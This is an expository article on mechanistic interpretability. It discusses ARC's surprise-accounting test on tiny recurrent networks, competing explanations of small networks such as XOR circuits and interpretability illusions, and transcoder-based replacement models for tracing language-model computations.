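ARC considers a network fully understood when the total surprise, in bits, is no greater than the bits of optimisation used to choose the network. Choosing the best of 2⁴⁰ (about a trillion) random networks takes 40 bits of optimisation.

### Ten weights

AlgZoo contains four families of networks, and ARC has spent the most time on the one that finds the position of the second-largest number in a list. For the list 3, 8, 5, the answer is the third position. These networks are recurrent, which means that they read one number at a time and update the same hidden units at each step:

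h₀ = 0

hₜ₊₁ = max(0, Whₜ + uxₜ)

scores = Vhₙ

Here xₜ is the number read at step t, counting from 0, and h is the list of hidden activations. The weights in u apply to the new number, those in W apply to the previous activations, and those in V turn the final activations into a score for each position. The network's answer is the position with the highest score. A network with d hidden units that reads n numbers has d + d² + nd weights, so a network with two hidden units that reads two numbers has ten.

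ARC wrote a perfect version of this ten-weight network by hand. If we call its hidden units p and q, it works like this:

new p = max(0, −p + q + x)

new q = max(0, p − q − x)

score for first position = p − q

score for second position = q − p

The difference p − q equals x₀ after the network reads x₀, and x₁ − x₀ after it reads x₁. The first position therefore gets the higher score when x₁ is larger, which is correct because x₀ is then the second-largest. With the inputs 3 and 5, for example, p is 3 and then 2, q stays at 0, and the final scores are 2 and −2.

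The trained network has the same signs but less tidy weights. After a rescaling that doesn't affect its outputs, its update rule is

new p = max(0, −αp + βq + x)

new q = max(0, γp − δq − x)

where α and δ are between 0 and 1, and β and γ are at least 1. If x₀ is positive, then p = x₀ and q = 0 after the first step. After the second, p = max(0, x₁ − αx₀) and q = max(0, γx₀ − x₁), which leaves three cases.

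| Second number | Active units | Network's answer |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ is less than αx₀ | q only | Second position, which is correct |
| x₁ is between αx₀ and γx₀ | p and q | Second position if Ax₀ > Bx₁, otherwise first |
| x₁ is more than γx₀ | p only | First position, which is correct |

A and B are positive numbers that depend on the weights. There are three similar cases when x₀ is negative. If we plot x₀ against x₁, the six cases are six wedges that meet at the origin. Within each wedge, the difference between the scores is a linear function of the inputs.

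The network can only make mistakes in the two middle wedges, where it should compare x₀ with x₁ but actually compares Ax₀ with Bx₁. ARC found that the two coefficients agree to within about 1 part in 2,048 in both wedges. The line where the network changes its answer is therefore off by an angle of about 1/4,096 of a radian in each. ARC draws the inputs from a normal distribution that favours no direction, so the error rate is the share of a full circle that these two slivers take up:

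2 × (1/4,096) ÷ 2π ≈ 1/13,000

This estimate is very close to the error rate that ARC measured. It takes only a few operations to compute, whereas sampling would need tens of thousands of runs to be as precise.

ARC counts about 40 bits of surprise in this explanation.

| What ARC checked | Surprise |
|---|---|
| The signs of all ten weights, and whether each of α, β, γ and δ is above or below 1 | 14 bits |
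| Which coefficient is larger in each of the four outer wedges | 4 bits |
| That the coefficients agree to 1 part in 2¹¹ in both middle wedges | 22 bits |

Almost nothing about the accuracy is surprising after that. ARC thinks 40 bits plausibly matches the optimisation that went into the network, since training probably had to make the coefficients in the middle wedges nearly equal. ARC is therefore fairly comfortable saying it fully understands the network. The count involves some judgement. For instance, the comparisons in the outer wedges follow from the sizes of α, β, γ and δ, so one could argue for 36 bits instead.

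### From 32 weights to 432

The next network that ARC describes has four hidden units, takes three numbers as input and is 98.5% accurate. It has only 32 weights, but ARC considered it too complicated to explain adequately one region at a time. ARC instead used approximate symmetries in the weights to handle many regions together. The resulting estimates are roughly as efficient as sampling, and ARC thinks it more or less fully understands the network, though it is less sure of this than it was for the ten-weight network. ARC also used what it had learned to write a better set of weights by hand, with 99.99% accuracy. Writing a working network by hand is close to the test of understanding that Lillicrap and Kording proposed.

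The 432-weight network has 16 hidden units, reads ten numbers and is 95.3% accurate. Each unit can be active or inactive at each of the ten steps, so there are up to 2¹⁶⁰ combinations, though many may never occur. At 32 bits each, the weights contain only 13,824 bits, and the optimisation can't have used more than that. An explanation that went through the combinations one by one would probably need far more bits.

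ARC therefore looked for features. It found that units 2 and 4 affect each other but receive almost nothing from the other units. If we call their activations m and e, they approximately follow the rule

new m = m + e

new e = max(0, x − m − e)

The table shows what these units do with the list 3, 1, 5, 2. It also includes units 6 and 7, which use m and e.

| Number read | Unit 2 (m) | Unit 4 (e) | Unit 6 | Unit 7 |
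|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 3 |

Unit 2 holds the largest number before the latest one, and unit 4 holds the amount by which the latest number exceeds it. Unit 7 holds the gap between the largest number so far and the latest, which is 5 − 2 = 3 at the end of this list. Unit 6 holds the same gap but excludes the number just before the latest, so it ends at 3 − 2 = 1. The two values differ only because the excluded number, 5, was the largest, so the difference shows that the largest number came just before the latest. Unit 1 is similar to unit 6 but excludes the number one place further back.

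ARC extended this pattern to write a network by hand that computes the largest number with each of the ten positions left out in turn. It is 99% accurate but needs 22 hidden units. The trained network has only 16, so it can't use this design as it stands, and ARC couldn't match most of those 16 to units in the handwritten version. In the previous section's terms, ARC has a mapping for the five units it has explained, but the remainder is most of the network. Most of the other 11 units have many strong connections and are harder to separate. ARC also hasn't worked out how the small errors in its approximations add up.

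ARC has challenged other researchers to estimate this network's accuracy from its weights as efficiently as sampling does. Running the network on one list takes about 2,900 multiplications. A sample of 1,000 lists takes 2.9 million and is typically off by about 0.7 percentage points, so a mechanistic method would have to be that accurate with the same number of multiplications. Anyone could guess one network's accuracy by luck, so ARC suggests testing the method on many versions of the network with random noise added to the weights. ARC would regard success as a major research breakthrough.

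### Two readers' attempts

Some readers described their attempts in the comments on ARC's post. One found a formula for the activity of units 1, 6, 7 and 8, based on the largest number so far, the second-largest so far and how long ago the largest appeared. It accounted for 99.2% of the variance overall and about 95% on some subsets of the data. But the reader had fitted the formula to recorded activations and only partly understood how the weights produced them. They also hadn't looked at ten of the other units or worked out how the network tracks the second-largest number's position.

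Another reader, Keane, replaced all but the two largest numbers in each list with 0. The network's accuracy rose to 100%, which suggests that the other eight numbers cause its mistakes. On these simpler lists, the hidden activations follow a spiral over time, and their final angle gives the position. A smaller adjustment, about a quarter of the size, encodes whether the largest number came before or after the second-largest.

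A respondent asked whether Keane could turn this description into a mechanistic estimate of the accuracy, which would mean deducing the correlations from the weights instead of observing them. Keane then worked out which units are active at each step. Knowing this, one can ignore the max operation and multiply the steps together into a single matrix.

This brought the description closer to the weights, but it requires a separate matrix for each of the 90 pairs of positions that the two largest numbers might occupy. It also applies only to lists with two non-zero numbers, on which the network doesn't make mistakes, so it can't explain why the accuracy on ordinary lists is 95.3% and not, say, 90%. A formula that accounts for 99.2% of the variance could have the same problem, because the mistakes might come from the other 0.8%.

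### Later progress

In May 2026, ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reported a method that could beat sampling on a different kind of network, MLPs whose weights are random because training hasn't started yet. The method starts with the distribution of the inputs and calculates each layer's averages, variances and more complicated correlations from those of the layer before, without running the network. For example, if the sum entering a unit follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, the unit's average output after the max operation is 1/√(2π), or about 0.4.

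For networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, the best versions of the method sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling while using less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. But they often took longer to run, because ARC had made no serious attempt to optimise them for the hardware. They also compare less well with sampling as networks get deeper.

The method depends on the weights being random. Training can create complicated correlations that the method doesn't track, and ARC expects trained networks to be much harder. In a 2026 overview of the research, an ARC researcher says that ARC doesn't yet fully understand any non-trivial problem that involves finding such structure and using it to improve an estimate.

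ARC hopes to go much further in the long term. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), the paper behind the May result, conjectures that mechanistic methods can match any other estimation method if they have a record of how training chose the weights. If so, one could estimate how often one chess network would beat another by reasoning about the rules and the strengths of the networks' strategies, without having them play.

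### Is this a test of understanding?

*Returning to ARC*, in which the organisation's executive director explains its strategy, defends the standard by comparing it with mathematics and physics. If simulated billiard balls keep ending up on one side of the table, a physicist would try to deduce this from how the balls move, and people would consider the result understood once the deduction roughly agreed with the experiment. But nobody can deduce from the weights of GPT-5.6, a large language model, how often it will solve a simple type of maths problem. The director thinks explanations for such behaviour exist, but gives less than even odds that finding them will be about as easy as finding the behaviour through training.

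The standard also makes it difficult to overlook unexplained units, because a researcher can't calculate the whole network's accuracy from a convincing account of only five of its 16 units.

Such calculations would be especially useful for rare events. *Competing with sampling* describes a hypothetical network that causes a catastrophe only if three independent conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. The chance of a catastrophe is 1 in 10¹⁸, so sampling would need about 10¹⁸ runs to detect one. Someone who knew about the three conditions could estimate their probabilities separately with about three million runs in total.

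But beating sampling is partly a matter of efficiency. A mechanic can understand an engine and still find it easier to measure its fuel consumption on the road than to calculate it from the blueprints. Nanda and colleagues explained how their network adds, predicted which frequencies it needs and used the explanation to help explain grokking. These are signs of understanding, even though they didn't calculate the network's accuracy from its weights with less computation than measuring it would take.

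In another respect, ARC's standard is less demanding than the ordinary idea of understanding, because no person has to understand the explanation. ARC expects that explanations of large networks might be as long and incomprehensible as the networks themselves, and plans to have an algorithm read them. If a network has memorised a list of unrelated facts, the list counts as an explanation under surprise accounting unless there is a better one. People couldn't easily learn from such an explanation, just as they can't from the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

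The standard also isn't fully precise. To rule out explanations that only state the network's accuracy, ARC requires an explanation to help estimate many randomly chosen quantities. But ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic". *Low probability estimation*, a talk on ARC's work, raises the possibility of defining mechanistic interpretability through the matching sampling principle.

ARC's standard therefore lets an explanation leave out less than ordinary understanding does, though it demands less in how easily people can follow the explanation. This strictness is only part of the reason the 432-weight network remains unexplained. Nobody has yet described how all of its units work together, even in the looser way that Nanda and colleagues described a network with about 500 times as many weights. Nanda's team could recognise the sines and cosines their network used, but the smaller network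 may not use any method that people already know.

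## Can conflicting explanations pass the same tests?

ARC couldn't find a full explanation of its 432-weight network, but researchers studying even smaller networks have found many incompatible explanations that pass the tests.

Conflicting explanations can pass the same tests in two ways. Several explanations may fit one network equally well, so the tests can't show which is right. Or several networks may solve the same task by different methods, so a correct explanation of one is wrong about the others. Better tests might narrow down the explanations of a single network, but the one that remains may still not apply to other networks.

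### Tens of thousands of explanations of XOR

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) trained a network to compute XOR and tried to list the explanations of it that pass standard tests. The network has two inputs, two hidden layers of three units each, and one output, so a computer can search it far more thoroughly than it could search a language model.

They first tried every way of removing units and connections, and found 85 circuits that still computed XOR perfectly on their own. For each circuit, they then looked for ways to interpret every unit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, that matched the unit's activations. They found an average of 535.8 interpretations per circuit, or about 45,500 in total.

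A made-up network shows how one circuit can have more than one interpretation:

u = max(0, 3x₁ − 2x₂)

v = max(0, 3x₂ − 2x₁)

output = 1 if u + v is more than 2.5, otherwise 0

| x₁ | x₂ | u | v | u + v | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

Two interpretations fit every row of the table. If only activations above 2 count as "true", u means "x₁ but not x₂", v means "x₂ but not x₁", and the last step is an OR. If any activation above 0 counts, u means x₁, v means x₂, and the last step computes XOR.

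An interchange intervention can distinguish these two interpretations. If we take u = 3 from the input (1, 0) and put it into a run on (0, 1), u + v becomes 6 and the output stays at 1. The first interpretation correctly predicts this, because the OR of two true values is 1. The second predicts 0, because the XOR of two true values is 0.

But interchange interventions can leave more than one explanation. Méloux and colleagues also chose an algorithm first, then looked for places where the network might implement it. Fifty-six logical formulas for XOR would fit in a network of this depth. They tested only two and found 159 mappings with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including some for each formula.

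An adder shows how this is possible. Suppose a network keeps three numbers in separate units and adds them in a single step:

h₁ = a, h₂ = b, h₃ = c

y = h₁ + h₂ + h₃

One explanation is that the network computes a + b first and represents the sum with h₁ and h₂ together. Replacing both values in a run on (1, 2, 3) with those from a run on (4, 5, 9) gives 4 + 5 + 3 = 12, as predicted. A rival explanation is that the network computes b + c first and represents that sum with h₂ and h₃. Replacing h₂ and h₃ in the same way gives 1 + 5 + 9 = 15, also as predicted. Both explanations score 100% over all pairs of inputs, although the network never computes either sum as a separate step.

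The totals for the XOR network depend partly on how one counts. Two circuits count as different even if one is the other plus a superfluous connection, and two mappings count as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different units. On the other hand, the researchers left out 54 of the formulas and didn't consider gates spread over several units when they interpreted circuits. The exact totals matter less than the fact that so many explanations passed the tests.

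The number of explanations also grows quickly with the size of the network. When Méloux and colleagues increased the size of the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect mappings from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect mapping, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four gates.

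Nobody can list all the explanations of a large network. But the researchers trained a bigger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, and found 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers alone. If the earlier layers contain any working circuit, the whole network has at least that many.

### When the mapping does the work

The mappings in these examples are simple. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) studied the effect of allowing complicated ones. Distributed alignment search normally uses a linear map to rotate a layer's activations into new coordinates before swapping. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require linearity, so Sutter and colleagues allowed any reversible map between activations and coordinates.

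They proved that, under five assumptions, there is then always a map that perfectly matches a network to an algorithm for the same task.

| Assumption | Is it realistic? |
|---|---|
| One could number the possible inputs 1, 2, 3 and so on | Yes, for text and digital images |
| No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer | Almost certainly true of transformers with random weights, if they calculate with unlimited precision |
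| In every layer, some setting of the activations leads to each possible output | Not guaranteed, but apparently close to true of language models |
| The network has enough units, in the right order, to give each of the algorithm's variables its own, with one to spare in each layer | Usually, since networks are much larger than the algorithms people propose |
| The network solves the task | True of the networks that people usually want to explain |

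The proof works by building the algorithm into the map. Suppose someone claims that a network computes a + b first. The map can give every new coordinate a value that identifies the whole input. Anyone can then get a + b from the coordinate assigned to it by looking up which input that value identifies.

If a researcher swaps this coordinate from the input (4, 5, 9) into a run on (1, 2, 3), the swapped coordinate identifies (4, 5, 9) while the others identify (1, 2, 3). The network never produces such a combination by itself, so whoever builds the map can choose which activations it maps to. They choose activations that make the network return 12. To support the claim that the network computes b + c first, they would instead choose activations that make it return 15. The third assumption guarantees that enough suitable activations exist for each combination to have its own.

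A map like this is an extreme case of fitting the data. The theorem shows that it exists, but it doesn't show that anyone could find it from a limited number of examples. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained maps on language models from the Pythia family, which have between 31 million and 410 million weights. The task was to complete sentences such as "Ann and Bob found a key, and Bob gave it to", where the answer is "Ann". The proposed algorithm checks whether the giver was named first or second, then picks the other name.

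With a complex enough map, the algorithm matched models of every size perfectly, even when their weights were random. Such models can't do the task, so this result goes further than the theorem, which assumes they can. The largest model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but one map scored nearly 100% at every stage. The scores of linear maps followed the model's performance much more closely.

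Findings that look informative with simple maps can also disappear with complex ones. In a small network trained to compare pairs of objects, linear maps fitted the proposed algorithms much worse in the third layer than in the first, which seemed to show where the network kept the relevant information. With non-linear maps, the difference between layers disappeared.

Attempts failed for one algorithm in that network, where even non-linear maps scored about 50%. The same kind of map could fit 1,000 training examples almost perfectly but not 1.28 million, so it was probably too small to store what the proof requires.

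### Interventions that use a dormant pathway

Linear maps have problems too. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, described an "interpretability illusion", in which an intervention has the predicted effect by using a pathway that the network doesn't normally use. They illustrate it with a network that copies its input:

h₁ = x, h₂ = 0, h₃ = x

y = 2h₂ + h₃

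The signal passes through h₃. Unit h₁ also holds the input but is disconnected from the output. Unit h₂ is dormant, meaning that it is always 0 but would affect the output if it changed.

Suppose we run the network on 1 and swap in the value of h₁ + h₂ from a run on 5. This combination rises from 1 to 5, while h₁ − h₂ stays at 1, so h₁ becomes 3 and h₂ becomes 2. The output is then 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as if we had swapped h₃. The swap produced this output by taking information from h₁, which is disconnected, and using it to switch on h₂, which is dormant. A researcher who saw only the output might instead conclude that the network stores its input in h₁ + h₂.

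Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 small, using sentences like the one about Ann and Bob. Earlier research had studied how the model keeps track of the order of the names, and had found no significant role for the MLP in one of the middle layers. But distributed alignment search found a direction in that MLP that seemed to carry this information. The table compares that direction with one in the running list of numbers that all the layers add to. A shift of 100% means that, on average, the model no longer prefers the right name to the wrong one.

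| What the researchers swapped | Shift towards the wrong name | Answers that changed |
|---|---|---|
| The whole MLP layer | −8% | 0% |
| The learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| That direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole running list | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| The learned direction in the list | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| That direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

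Removing the disconnected part eliminated most of the effect of the direction in the MLP, but almost none of the effect of the direction in the running list. MLPs can have many disconnected directions. This one has 3,072 units but adds only 768 numbers to the list, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activity have no effect on the output.

The illusion may also explain why researchers can sometimes change a fact stored in a model by editing a layer that doesn't seem to store it. Makelov and colleagues show that swapping activations along one direction has roughly the same effect as a simple edit to the weights. Such an edit could work by switching on a dormant pathway.

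### Is it an illusion?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed distributed alignment search, accept the calculations but reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They point out that in the copying network, even h₃, the direction everyone agrees is correct, fails the test of removing the disconnected part. Raising h₃ by 2 while lowering h₂ by 1 leaves the output unchanged, so the h₃ direction also has a disconnected part. With that part removed, swapping h₃ from a run on 5 into a run on 1 gives 1.8 instead of 5.

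They also think the evidence from GPT-2 is weak. Intervening on the direction in the MLP changed only 4.2% of answers, although the model gets 91.6% of these sentences right. They would count so small an effect as finding nothing. Makelov and colleagues had argued that counting changed answers is too strict a measure, because three components that each shifted the model's preference by half would together reliably change the answer.

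The broader objection is that a network can have more than one correct description. Wu and colleagues compare the copying network to the formula x − x + x, which one can see as copying x in two different ways. Makelov and colleagues partly concede this in a footnote, noting that if one rotates the coordinates of the hidden layer, the "illusory" direction takes over the role of h₃. But they add that in a real model, such a rotation would have to mix activations from different components, such as an MLP and the running list. They also find it implausible that so many MLP layers contain pairs of pathways that happen to cancel out. Atticus Geiger, who co-wrote the reply, is also an author of the 2024 published version of the original paper.

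Later work supports parts of both positions. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) investigates why swapping a learned part of a layer often changes the output more than swapping the whole layer. On one benchmark, the typical effect of swapping the learned part was two to three times as large. The same thing happens in the copying network. Swapping h₁ + h₂ + h₃ from a run on 5 into a run on 1 raises each unit by 8/3, and the output rises by 8, to 9. Swapping everything raises the output by only 4, to 5, because the rest of the activations lower it by 4.

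They prove that, to a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts always add up in this way. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole because the rest has an opposing effect, not because the part represents the concept more purely. They also trained directions just before the output in 14 models. Training that rewarded larger effects produced directions whose effects far exceeded the whole layer's, and training to match the whole layer's effect removed most of the excess. The excess therefore came mainly from how researchers had trained the directions.

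Researchers can therefore compare a direction's effect with that of the whole component, a simple check that doesn't depend on removing a disconnected part. In GPT-2, the MLP direction shifted the model's preference by 46.7%, while the whole MLP shifted it by −8%, so something in the rest of the layer normally cancels the direction's effect. That supports the warning by Makelov and colleagues, whatever the phenomenon is called. But the direction in their successful example also had a larger effect than the whole running list (140.7% versus 123.6%), so a larger effect alone doesn't show that a direction is wrong.

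Researchers have also tried to detect dormant pathways by checking whether an intervention produces unnatural activations. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) reports that many kinds of intervention often produce them. Some unnatural activations are harmless because they differ from natural ones only in directions that don't affect the output. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) tested ways to find the harmful ones in models with up to 7 billion weights. Measuring how far the changed activations were from natural ones failed on its benchmark. Testing the causal effects further downstream worked, but only when the dormant pathway was visible in individual units.

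Other researchers try to avoid the problem when they choose the directions. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) divides activations into parts that depend on each other as little as possible, instead of looking for the parts with the largest effect. In the copying network, h₁ and h₃ always have the same value, so putting them in separate parts would not make the parts less dependent on each other.

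### Different networks, different methods

Even a perfect test could only identify the method that one particular network uses. For example, the network that Nanda's team reverse-engineered adds numbers on a circle. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues trained similar networks on the same kind of sum, taking remainders after dividing by 59, and found that some used another method.

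The Clock method adds angles, which requires multiplying sines and cosines. A transformer can do this with attention. When the researchers fixed the attention so that it couldn't learn, the network instead used a method called the Pizza. The Pizza method also places the numbers on a circle, but averages the two positions.

A clock face shows how this works. The midpoint of 1 and 3 lies in the direction of 2. Doubling that direction's angle from 12 gives 4, which is 1 + 3. The midpoint of 10 and 3 lies in the direction halfway between 12 and 1. Doubling that angle gives 1, which is right because 10 + 3 is 13, or 1 on a clock.

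This method has a weakness that the Clock doesn't. The further apart two numbers are on the circle, the closer their average is to the centre, and the weaker the signal. The average of 12 and 6 is the centre, and so is the average of 3 and 9, even though the two sums have different answers (6 and 12). The average of numbers a and b is |cos(w(a − b)/2)| from the centre, where w is the angle between neighbouring numbers. With 59 positions, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but some come close.

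The researchers could tell the methods apart from how the outputs responded to small changes in the representations of the two inputs. The network with fixed attention treated both inputs symmetrically, unlike the Clock. When the researchers varied the networks' width and attention strength, they found sharp boundaries between the methods. Some networks ran several imperfect Pizzas in parallel, and others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves.

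This doesn't refute the explanation of the earlier network, but we can't assume that explanation applies to another network just because both solve the same task, even if they were trained on the same data.

Huang and Rajan (2026), in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy Across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, studied how common such differences are. They trained 3,400 recurrent networks to a similar level of performance on four tasks, such as remembering a value and comparing it with a later one. They then compared the networks' weights, how their activations changed over time, and how they behaved on sequences twice as long as those in training.

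| Change | Weights | Activations over time | Behaviour on longer sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harder task | More different | More alike | More alike |
| Features that adapt more to the data | More different | More alike | More different |
| Larger network | More alike | More alike | More alike |
| Penalty for using many connections | More alike | More alike | More alike |

Harder tasks may have fewer good solutions, which would explain why the activations became more alike. The weights became more different at the same time, so two networks can carry out similar computations with quite different weights. But networks with similar activations on the training task didn't always behave similarly elsewhere, as the second row shows.

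The effect of size shows why the two problems should be kept separate. Méloux and colleagues found more explanations of each network as they made the networks larger, while Huang and Rajan found that larger networks were more similar to each other. The networks and tasks were too different to compare directly, but both results could be true of the same networks. A large network might learn the same method each time it is trained, and there could still be thousands of ways to map that method onto its parts.

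### What each remedy costs

Researchers can exclude the maps in Sutter and colleagues' proof by allowing only linear ones, but they may then miss information that a network stores non-linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) describes small recurrent networks that store sequences this way, but reports no known example of a non-linear representation with a confirmed causal role in a large pretrained language model. Researchers who use only linear maps are unlikely to find one. They also can't use their results as independent evidence that networks store information linearly, because they have already assumed it.

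Restricting the maps to linear ones doesn't fully solve the problem either. The rival accounts of the three-number adder both use linear maps, as does the misleading swap in the copying network. Sutter and colleagues found that even linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, which suggests that the maps had learned part of the task themselves. Requiring each variable to have its own unit would rule out both accounts of the adder, but also correct explanations of any network that spreads a variable over several units.

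Another remedy is to prefer the simplest explanation. This would rule out a map that contains a huge lookup table, but nobody has a principled way to decide how much extra accuracy justifies a more complicated map. In Méloux and colleagues' experiments, choosing the simplest explanation still didn't leave just one. They also question dismissing an explanation because it needs one more unit than a completely different rival. In the adder, "a + b first" and "b + c first" are equally simple.

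Testing on new inputs has produced some of the clearest results. In Sutter and colleagues' main experiments on Pythia, the test sentences were new but reused names from the map's training data. When they trained maps on one set of names and tested them on another, even a complex map failed on the untrained model, showing that it depended on familiar names. On the trained model, a complex map still scored 100%, and a linear map did reasonably well.

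It is hard to know which kinds of new input will tell the explanations apart, since new sentences alone had not been enough. An explanation's failure on unfamiliar inputs can also be ambiguous, because the network may use a different method on them. And new inputs can't distinguish between explanations that agree on every input, like those of the adder.

Comparing a trained network with a random one shows how much of a score comes from the method of analysis. If the random network also scores 100%, the test gives no evidence about what training produced, though the explanation may still be true. Even a large gap between the two scores doesn't show that an explanation is true, since several incompatible explanations may all do better on the trained network. Comparing a learned direction with the whole layer is similarly limited, because a researcher can train the direction to match the whole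 layer's effect. The direction will then tend to pass the check whether or not it represents the right concept.

One can also accept several explanations and choose between them to suit the purpose. Méloux and colleagues note that physicists have two formulations of classical mechanics, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, which describe the world differently but make the same predictions. Wu and colleagues similarly defend distributed alignment search partly by arguing that its results help people predict and control a model. On this view, "a + b first" and "b + c first" are both acceptable because each correctly predicts the effects of its own swaps.

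This means giving up the claim that an explanation describes the steps the network actually takes. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes the related point that exact agreement under interventions doesn't by itself show where in a network each variable is represented. Méloux and colleagues suggest that people who want a single explanation should set stricter requirements, such as accounting for every state of the network and justifying the omission of any component. These requirements would exclude many partial circuits, but explanations that met them would be longer and harder to find.

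Accepting several explanations is also safe only for uses where they agree. Someone who only wants to predict the outputs of the XOR network with units u and v can use either interpretation, but someone who plans to change u needs the one in which u means "x₁ but not x₂".

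## Can a readable model stand in for an unreadable one?

A researcher who can't decide how to read a network's parts could train a second model whose parts are easier to read, and study that instead. In 2025, Anthropic did this by replacing some of the layers in existing language models, and OpenAI did it by training new models with very few connections. This adds a source of error, because a correct explanation of the readable model can be wrong about the original if the two work differently.

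### Why single neurons are hard to read

Many neurons, the units in a transformer's MLP layers, are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. This makes it hard to build an explanation from them, even though they are the natural parts to use. A common explanation for polysemanticity is superposition, which *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes as a network representing more features than it has dimensions. A layer of 1,000 neurons has room for only 1,000 directions at right angles to each other. If it represents more features than that, some of their directions must overlap, so reading one feature also picks up some of the others.

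This can still work if the features are rarely active. Suppose that one unit stores two features, f₁ and f₂, which are never negative:

h = f₁ − f₂

A later layer can read f₁ as max(0, h) and f₂ as max(0, −h). If f₁ is 3 and f₂ is 0, then h is 3 and both readings are right, but if f₂ is 2 instead, h is 1 and both are wrong. However, if each feature is active on 1% of inputs, independently of the other, both are active on only 1 input in 10,000. The max operation is essential because, as Shi and colleagues note, a purely linear reading leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained, however rare the features are.

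Neurons can also be polysemantic without superposition, as in the adder whose two units each mixed a + b with c. Those two quantities lay along perpendicular directions, so anyone who found the directions could read either quantity without interference from the other.

### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

If only a few of a network's features are active at once, researchers can look for them by describing each set of activations with as few directions as possible. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that does this. It turns a layer's activations, x, into a much longer list of candidate features, a, and then tries to rebuild the activations from that list:

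a = max(0, W₁x + b)

rebuilt x = W₂a

Training penalises errors in the rebuilt activations and the use of many features at once. Researchers then label each feature by reading the passages that activate it most.

A good score doesn't show that a sparse autoencoder has found the features the network uses. Shi and colleagues report that sparse autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on several standard evaluations.

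Sparse autoencoders also describe what a layer's activations contain, not how the next layer uses them. A transcoder is similar, but it predicts an MLP's output from its input, so it can take the MLP's place. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) tested transcoders on language models with up to 1.4 billion weights and found them at least as sparse, faithful and interpretable as sparse autoencoders.

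### Replacing the MLPs

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used a variant called a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads the transformer's running list of numbers at one layer, and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one:

aₗ = J(Eₗxₗ)

predicted yₗ = D₁→ₗa₁ + D₂→ₗa₂ + … + Dₗ→ₗaₗ

Here xₗ is the running list at layer l, aₗ is the list of features that read from it, and yₗ is the output of the original MLP. The matrices E and D come from training. The function J replaces any number below a threshold with 0 and leaves larger numbers unchanged.

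A cross-layer transcoder's features write to several layers because successive layers often strengthen the same signal. When a model completed "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders for each layer produced a chain of seven Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder reduced the chain to features in the first layer.

Ameisen and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders on an 18-layer research model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024. These are the results for the largest transcoder of each model:

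| | 18-layer model | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Total features | 10 million | 30 million |
| Average number active per token | 88 | 235 |
| Error in the predicted MLP outputs | 11.5% | 21.7% |

When researchers replaced all the MLPs in an 18-layer model with a transcoder, the resulting model gave the same most likely next token as the original on 50% of the test prompts. The test left out prompts where the original was wrong or more than 80% confident, so it was harder than ordinary text. Still, the replacement often fails as a general substitute, because errors in the early layers change what the later layers receive, and the transcoder was not trained on those altered inputs.

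### Tracing one prompt

To study a particular prompt, the researchers add an error term to the replacement model to correct for any difference between the transcoder's prediction and the MLP's real output. They also freeze the rescaling steps and attention patterns at their values in the original model. Attention patterns determine how much information each token takes from the others.

The corrected model gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, but the match is not evidence that the features are right. A transcoder with no features at all would match too, because the error terms would supply the entire output of every MLP. The explanation is useful only to the extent that the influence passes through features instead of error terms.

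After these corrections, every direct effect of one feature on another is linear, so the researchers can draw an attribution graph. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the possible outputs. The strength of each connection is the activation of the node it starts from multiplied by a fixed weight.

For example, suppose a "say Austin" feature receives input from three nodes. A "Texas" feature with activation 4 and weight 0.5 contributes 2, a "capital" feature contributes 3, and an error term contributes −1, for a total of 4. The researchers can trace the first two contributions further back, but not the third, because nothing in the graph leads to the error term.

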